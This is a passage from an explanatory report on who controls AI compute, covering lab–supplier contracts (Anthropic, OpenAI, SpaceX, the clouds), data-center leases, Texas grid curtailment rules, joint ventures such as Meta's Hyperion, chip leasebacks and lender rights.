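| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | As above for Microsoft; can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
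| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |

The amounts in this table don't add up to a meaningful total, because three are minimums and one is a maximum. The yearly rates are more informative. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its contract and gets about $34 billion a year for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together. SpaceX's fee at full delivery is about $37 billion a year. Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with the three clouds, but on these figures SpaceX could be its largest single supplier in 2027, and SpaceX is also the supplier that can most easily leave its contract.

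Anthropic pays extra for short commitments. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute under such commitments, and said that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. That was about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter, but probably less than half of the capacity, given the higher price. Anthropic does not name the provider, but SpaceX earned a similar amount, about $5.03 billion, from its largest customer in the same quarter. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

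The long contracts protect Anthropic from losing its suppliers, but they don't guarantee that the compute will arrive on time. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. If Microsoft fails to deliver a block of capacity, Anthropic can cancel that block and save the money, but it would still have to find the chips elsewhere, probably at short notice and at the higher price.

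Anthropic has signed commitments totaling about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Some of this is for equipment that Anthropic leases more directly, in data centers that partners run for it. The September draft described leases connected with the chip company Broadcom that neither side could cancel except after a default. Special purpose vehicles will own part of this equipment. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity its suppliers deliver and on what terms.

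*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classifies about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as less certain. This amount comes from arrangements that a party can already terminate, or that will start only if a supplier obtains financing, a building or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease for its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the uncertain amount falls due by September 2027, which is less than two months of SpaceX's fees. The $213.8 billion therefore probably leaves out most of the SpaceX spending that either side could cancel, which would make the total that might never be spent larger.

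### OpenAI and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. This gave OpenAI access to far more compute than it could have bought, but if Microsoft was slow to build, OpenAI could not simply rent from a competitor. OpenAI started using Oracle's data centers in 2024 through an arrangement that extended Microsoft's cloud platform.

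In January 2025, on the day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, Microsoft said it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and would have a right of first refusal instead. OpenAI then quickly signed with other suppliers. Its contracts with CoreWeave grew to as much as $22.4 billion by September 2025. In July, it agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity, and press reports put the value of its Oracle contract at about $300 billion over roughly five years.

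Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute in October 2025, as part of the agreement that let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional company. In return, OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026 the two companies expanded that contract by $100 billion over eight years.

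Even after OpenAI could rent chips from other clouds to train its models, it still had to use Microsoft's cloud to serve developers who built on those models through its programming interface. The two companies ended this requirement in April 2026. Under the new terms, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and normally gets its products first, but OpenAI may offer them through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.

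OpenAI can now move work between suppliers, and no supplier can veto its contracts with another. To get this freedom, it made very large commitments. The headline figures don't show how firm those commitments are, because the announcements gave no exit terms comparable to those in Anthropic's prospectus. In the SpaceX deal, for example, the obligation is much smaller than the headline total.

### Does the provider or the lab have the upper hand?

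Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Fortune that whoever controls the data center "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now." The argument for this view is that a lab without compute can't serve its customers or train its next model, and its provider can take the compute away. The opposing view is that a provider that has spent billions on a site for one lab needs that lab's business, because it has no other customer to pay for the site.

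A provider's threat is strongest when the provider can replace the lab more easily than the lab can replace it. SpaceX was roughly in this position in 2026. It told the SEC that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was scarce, or used for SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and need not publish the contract. But Google's demand gives the claim some support. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google already pays SpaceX $920 million a month, and that Musk says Google wants more.

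SpaceX also had little to lose from a specialised design, because it had built Colossus 1 for Grok and could use it for Grok again. But Anthropic would have had to replace compute that made up perhaps half of its quarterly compute spending, and new chips take months to install.

A cloud provider's threat to cut off a lab is much harder to use during a long fixed term. If Google cut off Anthropic without cause, Anthropic could end the contract, and Google would lose whatever remained of the contract's $121.3 billion minimum and probably face a claim for damages. Google might find other customers for the chips, but it would have shown every other large customer that a long contract with Google was unreliable. Google could instead deliver new capacity late or favour its own models when chips are short. That would be harder to prove and might not be a serious breach, so it seems a more realistic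 worry for Anthropic than a sudden cut-off.

A lab's power over its provider depends on the same conditions in reverse. The lab needs spare capacity in the market, so that it can move and the provider can't easily find a new customer. It also needs a contract that ends soon or that it can terminate. Debt puts more pressure on the provider, which has to keep making payments while its machines are idle. CoreWeave, which gets most of its revenue from one customer, would be badly exposed if that customer could leave. SpaceX is less exposed because it has other businesses, though its largest customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter.

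A take-or-pay contract removes the lab's bargaining power only while the lab has the money to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can often reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own obligations run for up to a decade or more. If its revenue fell sharply, its suppliers might accept lower payments rather than push it into bankruptcy and look for new tenants in a weak market. The weaker its finances, the larger the concessions it could ask for. Anthropic is a long way from that point, with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September against $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year.

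The length of a contract affects how much the lab and the provider gain or lose when market rents change. Suppose a lab rents a cluster for $100 million a month, and a shortage then raises the market rent to $150 million. If the contract has four years left and neither side can cancel, the lab saves $50 million a month, or $2.4 billion in total. If either side can leave on 90 days' notice, the lab can be sure of saving only about $150 million before it has to pay the new price or lose the machines. If the market rent instead falls to $50 million, the lab overpays by the same amounts. A 90-day clause therefore favours the provider in a shortage and the lab in a glut, even though both have the same right to leave.

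How hard either side can bargain before the other leaves depends on how difficult it is to switch. Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips need different software, so a lab that has written everything for one of them can't quickly move to another. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building a system that distributes its work across all three and AMD's chips. This makes any one supplier less able to dictate terms, but it helps much less if all of these chips are already rented out in a shortage. In a statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic still described Amazon as its "primary cloud provider and training partner."

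With compute scarce in late 2026, the SpaceX agreements favour SpaceX once it can give notice. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more balanced, because Anthropic can't leave and the cloud providers would lose a lot by forcing it out. OpenAI and its largest suppliers are probably in a similar position, though this is hard to judge without knowing their exit terms.

The balance could change if suppliers fail to build what they have promised. Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with long-term capacity as it becomes available, but some suppliers must first borrow the money to build that capacity. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centers. He owns a competing supplier, so he benefits if people believe this. If he is right, some of the new capacity will be late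 or never built, and Anthropic will need SpaceX's chips for longer, during a period when SpaceX can take them back on 90 days' notice.

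## What do the owners of the site and its power supply control?

Many of the cloud companies that rent compute to AI labs are tenants themselves. Their landlords and utilities can shut down the chips but normally can't choose what runs on them. The owner of a site with a large grid connection can also decide who uses that connection once the current lease ends.

### What the lease covers

The more of a facility a landlord runs, the more it can interfere with. The table shows the usual division between landlord and tenant, though individual leases vary.

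| | Powered shell | Build-to-suit | Colocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building | Landlord owns it | Landlord owns it and builds it to one tenant's design | Landlord owns it |
| Cooling and backup power | Tenant installs and maintains them | Depends on the lease | Landlord owns and maintains them |
| Servers | Tenant or its customers | Tenant or its customers | Tenant or its customers |
| Network | Tenant | Usually the tenant | Tenant inside its own space; landlord often provides the links to outside carriers |

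AI servers overheat within minutes without cooling. A colocation landlord can therefore stop them by turning off the power or the cooling. The landlord of a powered shell usually controls only the power connection.

Leases also differ in who pays the running costs. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of its rent. The tenant usually hires the maintenance staff too, so the landlord has little to do on the site. Under a gross lease, the landlord covers these costs out of the rent. Under a "modified gross" lease, the landlord and tenant split them.

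### Why AI companies want old cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin mining uses a lot of electricity, so mining companies spent years obtaining large grid connections. Those connections are now hard to get. In June 2026, the projects waiting to connect to the main Texas grid would have needed 438 gigawatts, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August the queue had reached 474 gigawatts, more than 500 times what the computing equipment at Abilene can draw. Many of these projects are probably speculative, since a developer can ask to connect at several sites and build at only one.

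In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections while the state audited the queue. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). A cryptocurrency mine that is already connected does not have to wait for the audit unless it needs more power.

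The old bitcoin-mining buildings are worth much less than the grid connection, because most of them lack the cooling and backup power that AI servers need. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, is putting up new buildings for AI at its Lake Mariner campus in New York State, for $8 million to $10 million per megawatt. The campus already had two high-voltage transmission lines.

Some miners rent out only the site, while others also buy the chips.

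| | Core Scientific and CoreWeave | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | IREN and Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the miner supplies | Site and building | Site and building | Site, building and chips |
| Who supplies the chips | CoreWeave | Fluidstack, its customers or other partners | IREN |
| Initial term | 12 years for leases that had not begun by the end of 2025 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Value | About $9.9 billion of future rent, from all of Core Scientific's tenants | About $6.7 billion for three leases at Lake Mariner | About $9.7 billion |

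At the end of 2025, Core Scientific expected $1.77 billion from leases already under way and $8.17 billion from leases that had not begun. More than 80% of its future rent depended on space it had yet to hand over. CoreWeave, a tenant, funded $226.2 million of the $279.2 million that Core Scientific spent on buildings and equipment in the last quarter of 2025. CoreWeave therefore has a lot of money in buildings it does not own, which may be one reason it tried to buy Core Scientific. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that CoreWeave planned to acquire the company for about $9 billion in shares. The deal did not close that year as planned, and Core Scientific reported its 2025 results as a separate company.

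IREN sells Microsoft a cloud service from its campus in Childress, Texas. IREN expects about $1.94 billion a year from 200 megawatts of computing equipment, or $9.7 million per megawatt. TeraWulf's first two leases bring in less than a fifth of that per megawatt. But IREN has to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for $5.8 billion, or $29 million per megawatt. Microsoft pays 20% of the contract value in advance, according to TechInformed, enough to cover about a third of the Dell bill.

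Owning the chips gives IREN much more control than TeraWulf has. IREN can cut off Microsoft's access without shutting off the power. When the contract ends in 2031, IREN will have a working cluster to rent to someone else, whereas TeraWulf gets back only a building with power and cooling when a Fluidstack lease ends. IREN also takes the larger risk, because its chips may not be worth much by 2031.

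### How Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent

Fluidstack is a neocloud that builds and runs clusters for AI labs. In August 2025 it leased two buildings at Lake Mariner, with more than 200 megawatts between them, from Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary. The leases are worth about $3.7 billion over ten years, which averages about $370 million a year in rent. TeraWulf expects to keep 85% of the rent after operating costs, taxes and insurance.

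TeraWulf needed to borrow money for construction, and lenders had to consider whether Fluidstack could keep paying for a decade. Google therefore agreed to a $1.8 billion credit backstop, which is close to the $1.6 billion to $2 billion cost of the buildings for 200 megawatts.

In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), which includes the agreement, lists warrants for 41,011,803 shares at one cent each, so Google can buy about 8% of TeraWulf for roughly $410,000. Fluidstack soon leased a third building, and Google added $1.4 billion to its backstop in exchange for warrants on another 32.5 million shares, according to TipRanks. This raised the backstop to $3.2 billion and Google's potential stake to about 14%. Google also backs $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at a joint venture with TeraWulf in Abernathy,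 Texas, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf.

While Fluidstack pays its rent, Google pays nothing under the backstop and has no say over what runs in the buildings. If Fluidstack misses its rent or becomes insolvent, Akela must notify Google immediately. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do:

- **Take over the lease.** Google pays the overdue rent and replaces Fluidstack as the tenant.
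- **Let the lease end.** Google pays a termination fee and receives a share of Akela, equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site. A fee of half the cost would give Google half of Akela.
- **Wait.** If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can cover the rent and postpone its decision.

Under the agreement, Google can pay the fee and let the lease end only if the default comes after the first six years, or if the installed equipment can use less than half of an agreed amount of power. Otherwise it has to take over the lease. The summary at the front of TeraWulf's filing leaves out these conditions and describes a free choice between the two options.

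Suppose Fluidstack became insolvent after three years, with both buildings full and two months' rent unpaid. Google would immediately owe about $62 million for the unpaid rent, then about $31 million a month as the tenant. Rent for the remaining seven years would come to about $2.6 billion, more than the $1.8 billion TeraWulf announced. Google would also have a right to leave the lease early, which probably limits its cost. TeraWulf left the terms of that right and the schedule of termination fees out of the public filing.

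Taking over the lease would give Google the space but not the servers, unless it already owned them. Google would have to offer to let Fluidstack's largest customers, those buying services that need at least 200 megawatts, stay for up to a year at a reasonable rent. After that it could install its own chips or bring in another company. Other unnamed "providers" with equipment in the buildings also have the right to fix a default by Fluidstack and, in some circumstances, to take over the leases.

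### What can a landlord do to its tenant?

A landlord can stop a tenant's computing immediately by cutting the power or the cooling. Locking out the tenant's staff takes longer to work, because the tenant can run its servers remotely until they need repair. Unless the lease allows it, either step would expose the landlord to a claim for damages and cost it the rent it needs to repay its loans.

Ending a lease takes longer. Before Akela can seek to end Fluidstack's lease over a default, it must notify Google and give Google a chance to fix the default. If the default is unpaid rent, Google has 15 days to say that it will pay, and 30 days from receiving a correct invoice to pay.

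A landlord can decline to renew a lease, but large tenants often negotiate options to extend it. Fluidstack has two five-year options at Lake Mariner, and if it exercises both, TeraWulf cannot refuse to renew until the lease has run for 20 years. The original chips will be obsolete long before then.

The landlord has the most freedom over expansion. TeraWulf gave Fluidstack only 30 days of exclusivity on the third building. If Fluidstack had not leased the building in that time, TeraWulf could have leased those 160 megawatts to a competitor. Refusing a tenant more space breaks no contract, and because new grid connections are so scarce, it is probably a more useful threat than eviction.

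A tenant whose landlord leases the land also needs protection from the companies higher in the chain of leases. At Lake Mariner, Somerset Operating Company owns the land and leases part of it to a TeraWulf subsidiary, Terawulf Brookings. Brookings subleases that part to Akela, which leases the buildings to Fluidstack. If Brookings stopped paying Somerset, Somerset might end the main lease, and Fluidstack could lose its right to the buildings even if it had paid all its rent.

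A non-disturbance clause requires whoever takes over the site to honour the tenant's lease. Lenders that might seize the site often sign one too. Fluidstack has this protection if Brookings or Akela defaults on the leases above its own. It must also receive notice before anyone ends those leases, and it may pay the missing rent itself. Such clauses usually protect a tenant only while it keeps to its own lease, and they don't bind the utility.

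### When can the grid operator cut the power?

Texas has unusually explicit rules on this. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, or Senate Bill 6, became law in 2025 and covers the ERCOT grid. (Federal emergency orders over electricity are a separate power.)

In the worst shortages, ERCOT has utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout, which is called firm load shed. Senate Bill 6 requires utilities to be able to cut off customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025, with exceptions for critical industrial sites and gas facilities. Any equipment this requires must be installed before the customer connects. The utility must consult the customer where feasible but does not need the customer's consent.

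Another rule covers new or expanded connections at sites that would draw more than 75 megawatts and have enough backup generation for at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility order such a site to switch to its generators or reduce its load. A data center could keep running within its emissions limits if its generators can power the whole site. If they can power only half of it, the data center would have to shut down the rest, but its operator could choose which jobs to keep running.

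Large customers can also volunteer to cut their demand for payment, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The rules are stricter for a new data center that draws power directly from an existing power plant beside it. ERCOT studies the arrangement, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas can then approve it, reject it or attach conditions. In July 2026 the commission approved a 260-megawatt AI data center next to a wind farm on the condition that it can shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, according to Utility Dive. A physical breaker will disconnect it if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice "when practicable", and the data center cannot earn money from demand response programmes tied to the arrangement. A site of this size could hold up to about 320,000 H100e with chips like those at Abilene.

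This data center is the second planned for the site, and the first already faced a curtailment requirement. Crusoe, the developer, and Ensign, the planned operator of the site, argued that forcing everything offline was disproportionate. The commission replied that if the second data center kept running while the first shut down, less of the wind farm's power would reach the grid. Chris Talley of the energy data company GridTracker said the design "now essentially requires full backup capacity", though he called this an untested assumption.

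The 2025 cut-off date may make old mining sites even more valuable. A mine that connected before then is exempt from the new firm load shed requirement, but the other rules may apply if it expands. The law does not specify what happens when a mine replaces its bitcoin machines with AI servers on the same connection.

Texas can also withhold power from sites that have not yet connected. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that data centers in the queue could be denied access to the grid if they do not disclose their ownership and finances. The state's Public Utility Commission adopted its standards for new large connections on 18 September, after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending the deadlines for projects to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Senate Bill 6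 also requires applicants to show that they own, lease or have some other legal right to the site. A neocloud with chips and customers but no land would therefore need a landlord before it could get its own large connection.

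## Who directs data centers owned by joint ventures and special purpose vehicles?

Some technology companies own part of the joint venture that leases them a data center. Meta leases Hyperion, its AI campus in Louisiana, from a joint venture in which it holds 20% and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80%. But Meta builds and manages the campus and will choose what runs there.

### How these deals work

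The details vary, but most deals follow the same steps:

1. A technology company and one or more investors (the sponsors) set up an SPV, sometimes as part of a joint venture.
2. The investors put in some cash, and the SPV borrows the rest from banks or bond buyers.
3. The SPV builds a campus or buys chips. In some deals it buys them from the technology company itself.
4. The technology company leases the campus or chips from the SPV, often under a triple-net lease.
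5. The SPV repays its lenders from the rent, and the investors keep what is left. When the lease ends, the SPV can renew it, find another tenant or sell the property.

The main attraction of joint ventures and special purpose vehicles is outside capital. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies have to finance nearly all of the leased equipment before Anthropic can use it.

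An SPV also limits what its owners can lose. If it can't repay its debts, its lenders can normally claim only the SPV's own property, so they usually want the technology company to guarantee some of the payments. This guarantee puts part of the risk back on that company.

Sponsors also want to report less debt. The five hyperscalers doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, according to the rating agency Moody's, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) quotes a technology analyst at a large bank who thinks reporting less debt is the whole point of such deals.

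Lenders mostly look at the tenant's credit. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on the Hyperion financing, describes a data center bond's rating as in substance a rating of the lease. The tenant's credit limits how high the rating can go, and careful drafting can only bring the bond closer to that limit.

### Who does what at Hyperion

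Meta and Blue Owl announced their joint venture in October 2025 and agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes. Blue Owl contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received a one-time payment of about $3 billion from the venture, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026).

The borrower is an SPV named Beignet Investor. AllMind AI's *AI Spending* identifies Beignet as the joint venture's majority owner, which puts it on Blue Owl's side of the deal, though some accounts treat it as the joint venture itself. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% interest and fall due in 2049. That is more than the whole development budget, probably because Beignet must pay interest for more than three years before Meta's rent begins.

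The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. Meta could have borrowed more cheaply itself. *Study* (findvalue23) compares the bonds' 6.58% with the 5.44% on Meta's own long-term bonds, a difference of about $310 million in the first year.

High Yield Harry reports in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* that Meta will start paying rent on 1 June 2029 and can stay for five successive four-year terms. Four years is short, since Bisnow notes that leases of this size usually run for at least ten. If Beignet repays its bonds in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years Meta could stay, it will pay about $2.5 billion a year and still owe about $24 billion in 2033, when Meta can first leave.

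To protect the investors, Meta gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when Meta leaves. If the agreed amount were $25 billion and the campus were worth $18 billion, Meta would owe the $7 billion difference, or the cap on its payment if that were lower. The cap is not public, but MTS cites an analysis by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest which found that the guaranteed value stays above the outstanding debt.

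Meta says the guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations, so it appears to cover all four dates on which Meta could decline to renew. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war among lenders.

Meta also took on much of the construction risk. It must cover costs above 105% of the budget, according to findvalue23, and pay full rent even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits that the venture refunds gradually. In return, Meta remains the site's developer and property manager, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus*.

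Almost none of Meta's operational control comes from its 20% stake. As the tenant of the whole campus, it decides what runs there. The $27 billion budget covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not servers, so Meta also has to supply the chips. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives Hyperion as a future example of jointly owned compute, but on these terms the investors would own only part of the campus.)

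As property manager, Meta can stop the computing too, because it runs the power and cooling on the landlord's behalf.

A tenant can have much the same control without owning any part of its landlord. Oracle has leased all of a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan from an SPV set up by the developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). Oracle's parent company guarantees the leases, and the SPV borrowed $14 billion on the basis of those leases.

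Meta has less freedom to give the Hyperion campus to someone else. It can probably let another company use its servers, but handing over the buildings would mean transferring the lease. Clifford Chance recommends that landlords allow transfers to unrelated companies only if the new tenant meets a credit rating or net worth requirement. The Hyperion lease is not public, but the lenders relied heavily on Meta's credit and probably insisted on a similar condition.

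### What can a passive partner veto?

Blue Owl owns most of the joint venture, but Meta runs the campus. Passive partners in such ventures usually negotiate a list of decisions that need their consent, and sometimes a right to replace the manager.

| Usual right | What the partner can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Veto over a sale | Keep the site from passing to an owner it doesn't want |
| Veto over new debt | Block an expansion that needs borrowing, and keep new lenders from getting a claim on the site |
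| Approval of budgets and major contracts | Delay upgrades, or reject a lease to a new tenant |
| Replacement of the manager, usually only after a serious failure | Put another company in charge of power, cooling and physical access |
| Veto over a bankruptcy filing | Keep the other partner from putting the venture into bankruptcy on its own |

None of these rights lets a partner choose which model to train. The right to replace the manager comes closest to operational control, because a new manager could physically shut down the servers, though it would still have to honour the tenant's lease. The partner would also need a replacement that lenders trust, since rating agencies assess a data center's manager separately and a weak manager can lower the bond's rating.

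There is no public information on which of these rights Blue Owl has. According to MTS, the venture's voting terms are in an offering document that only large institutional investors may read, under a confidentiality agreement. Sovereign wealth funds can hold the same kinds of rights in other ventures, though government limits on foreign investors may narrow those rights.

Blue Owl's 80% stake would matter much more if Meta left. Meta's lease would no longer determine who uses the campus, and the joint venture would have to find a new tenant or a buyer.

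### Does Meta control the joint venture in accounting terms?

Accountants also have to decide who controls the joint venture, because this determines whose books show its debt. They classify the Hyperion venture as a variable interest entity, a company in which voting shares alone are a poor guide to control. A company is the "primary beneficiary" of such an entity if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's financial results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. The primary beneficiary must add the entity's assets and debts to its own accounts. Meta decided that it is not the Hyperion venture's primary beneficiary, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026).

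Meta seems to meet the condition about losses. It put its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.95 billion at the end of 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*. Its ownership stake accounts for only $1.83 billion of this, and the rest includes lease commitments and future funding. Most of the exposure therefore comes from promises Meta made as tenant and guarantor, though it does not expect to lose close to the maximum.

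The result therefore depends on which activities matter most. If they are building and running the campus, Meta directs them. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) points out that Meta knows how to operate data centers, while Blue Owl is an investment company. If finding a new tenant or a buyer after Meta leaves matters most, Blue Owl may have more say. Meta's accounting is much easier to defend in the second case.

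Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the hardest judgments in an audit. The rating agencies disagree. S&P told investors that a site's importance to Meta's business "is normally a reason to consolidate", but that Meta could leave freely enough to justify keeping the venture off its books. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

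Meta's freedom to leave now looks less useful than it did in 2025. The joint venture's campus has a capacity of 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Meta has since committed more than $50 billion to expand the whole site to 5 gigawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. If Meta left the venture's buildings in 2033, it would give up a large part of its biggest AI site.

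Under a separate test, a contract counts as a lease if the customer gets nearly all the benefit of a particular asset and directs how it is used. Meta will do both once the buildings open, so it will have to record its right to use them and the rent it owes. But US rules let Meta leave out renewals until they are "reasonably certain", and payments under the guarantee until they are "probable". If the rent only just covers the bond payments, four years of rent comes to about $10 billion, though Meta may use the campus for 20 years.

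Meta can therefore control the use of the buildings in accounting terms without controlling the company that owns them. The lease test is more useful for determining who can train a model at Hyperion.

### The chips that SpaceX leases

Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm led by the SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, began leasing Nvidia chips to xAI in October 2025. By April 2026 the two companies had signed three leases that will cost close to $20 billion in total, according to *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, guarantees the payments.

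One Valor fund spent $5.4 billion on chips and other equipment for these leases. Funds managed by Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. Nvidia, whose chips the fund bought, invested in it as a limited partner, which normally has no role in management.

An xAI subsidiary sold the chips to Valor and then rented them back. Accountants treat this as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the chips. In its filing, SpaceX calls the deals a "failed sale leaseback" because the subsidiary kept control. SpaceX therefore records about $9 billion as debt to Valor, as if Valor had lent the money with the chips as collateral. Roytburg infers that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, insisted on this treatment.

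The accounts match SpaceX's registration statement, in which the company stresses its flexibility in dividing its data centers' capacity between its own models and outside customers. If any of Valor's chips are in the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents, then Valor owns them, SpaceX decides who gets them, and Anthropic decides what runs on them.

If xAI no longer needs the chips, Valor's SPV can lease or sell them to other companies, according to the investment platform Longport. But the SPV paid only for the chips, and xAI owns the land under Colossus 2, so a new user would need either SpaceX's permission to leave the chips there or another building with enough power.

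Valor seems to expect little from resale. Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips* reports that Valor told investors to expect annual returns of over 22% if it sells the equipment for a quarter of the purchase price after five years, and almost 17% if it sells the chips for scrap. Those returns are possible only if xAI's rent pays for the chips by itself, so Valor's investors depend mainly on xAI continuing to pay.

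SpaceX signed a larger lease on 1 December 2026 with a company that an Apollo affiliate manages. The lessor will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment for data centers that SpaceX selects, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it, and the rest over 19 quarters at about 8.28% interest. Once it has paid in full, SpaceX can buy the chips for a nominal sum.

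Under this lease, the Apollo-managed lessor will probably never get working chips back to give to anyone else unless SpaceX defaults. If SpaceX ends the lease early, it has to pay the remaining balance and compensation, and if it pays to the end, it can take title to the chips.

### The TPUs that Anthropic leases

Broadcom develops TPUs with Google and supplies them to Anthropic. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward a five-year lease of TPU capacity, about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

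Anthropic's subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter, and Broadcom accepts Anthropic's promissory notes as payment, so Anthropic receives no cash for the notes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic can use the chips now and pay for part of them years later.

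Apollo and Blackstone also arranged SPVs that buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026). Broadcom backs the residual value for about $30 billion of the debt, so lenders rely on Broadcom's credit more than Anthropic's. A further $36 billion deal was under discussion. These figures may be unreliable because the publisher credits the article to a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer. It is also unclear how the SPVs relate to the lease from Broadcom itself.

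As long as Anthropic meets its lease terms, it decides what runs on the TPUs. After a default, Broadcom can put heavy pressure on Anthropic without interfering with the machines. Some defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due at once while limiting Anthropic's use of the Broadcom loan to pay them. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates possible conflicts of interest that could affect Anthropic's access to compute.

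If Anthropic left, an SPV that owned the TPUs would normally be the one to lease or sell them, subject to its lenders' rights. Broadcom would have a strong reason to help, since it would have to cover some of the loss if the chips were worth less than it had promised. TPUs have fewer possible users than Nvidia chips, because most AI companies have written their software for Nvidia. Google and its cloud customers are the obvious candidates. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements before filing them, and it is not publicly known whether Google or Broadcom could veto a new user.

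## What can lenders do if a loan secured by AI chips goes into default?

After a default, lenders can take over the borrower's bank accounts, demand immediate repayment of the whole debt, and sell the chips or the company that owns them. They usually can't run the chips themselves, and a bankruptcy court can make them wait. CoreWeave, the neocloud, has published more of its loan agreements than most borrowers, and those agreements show how these powers work.

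### How CoreWeave borrows against its chips

CoreWeave borrows through delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), in which lenders commit a sum at the start and the borrower draws it in stages as the chips arrive. The terms below come from CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, a $3.1 billion loan signed in May 2026.

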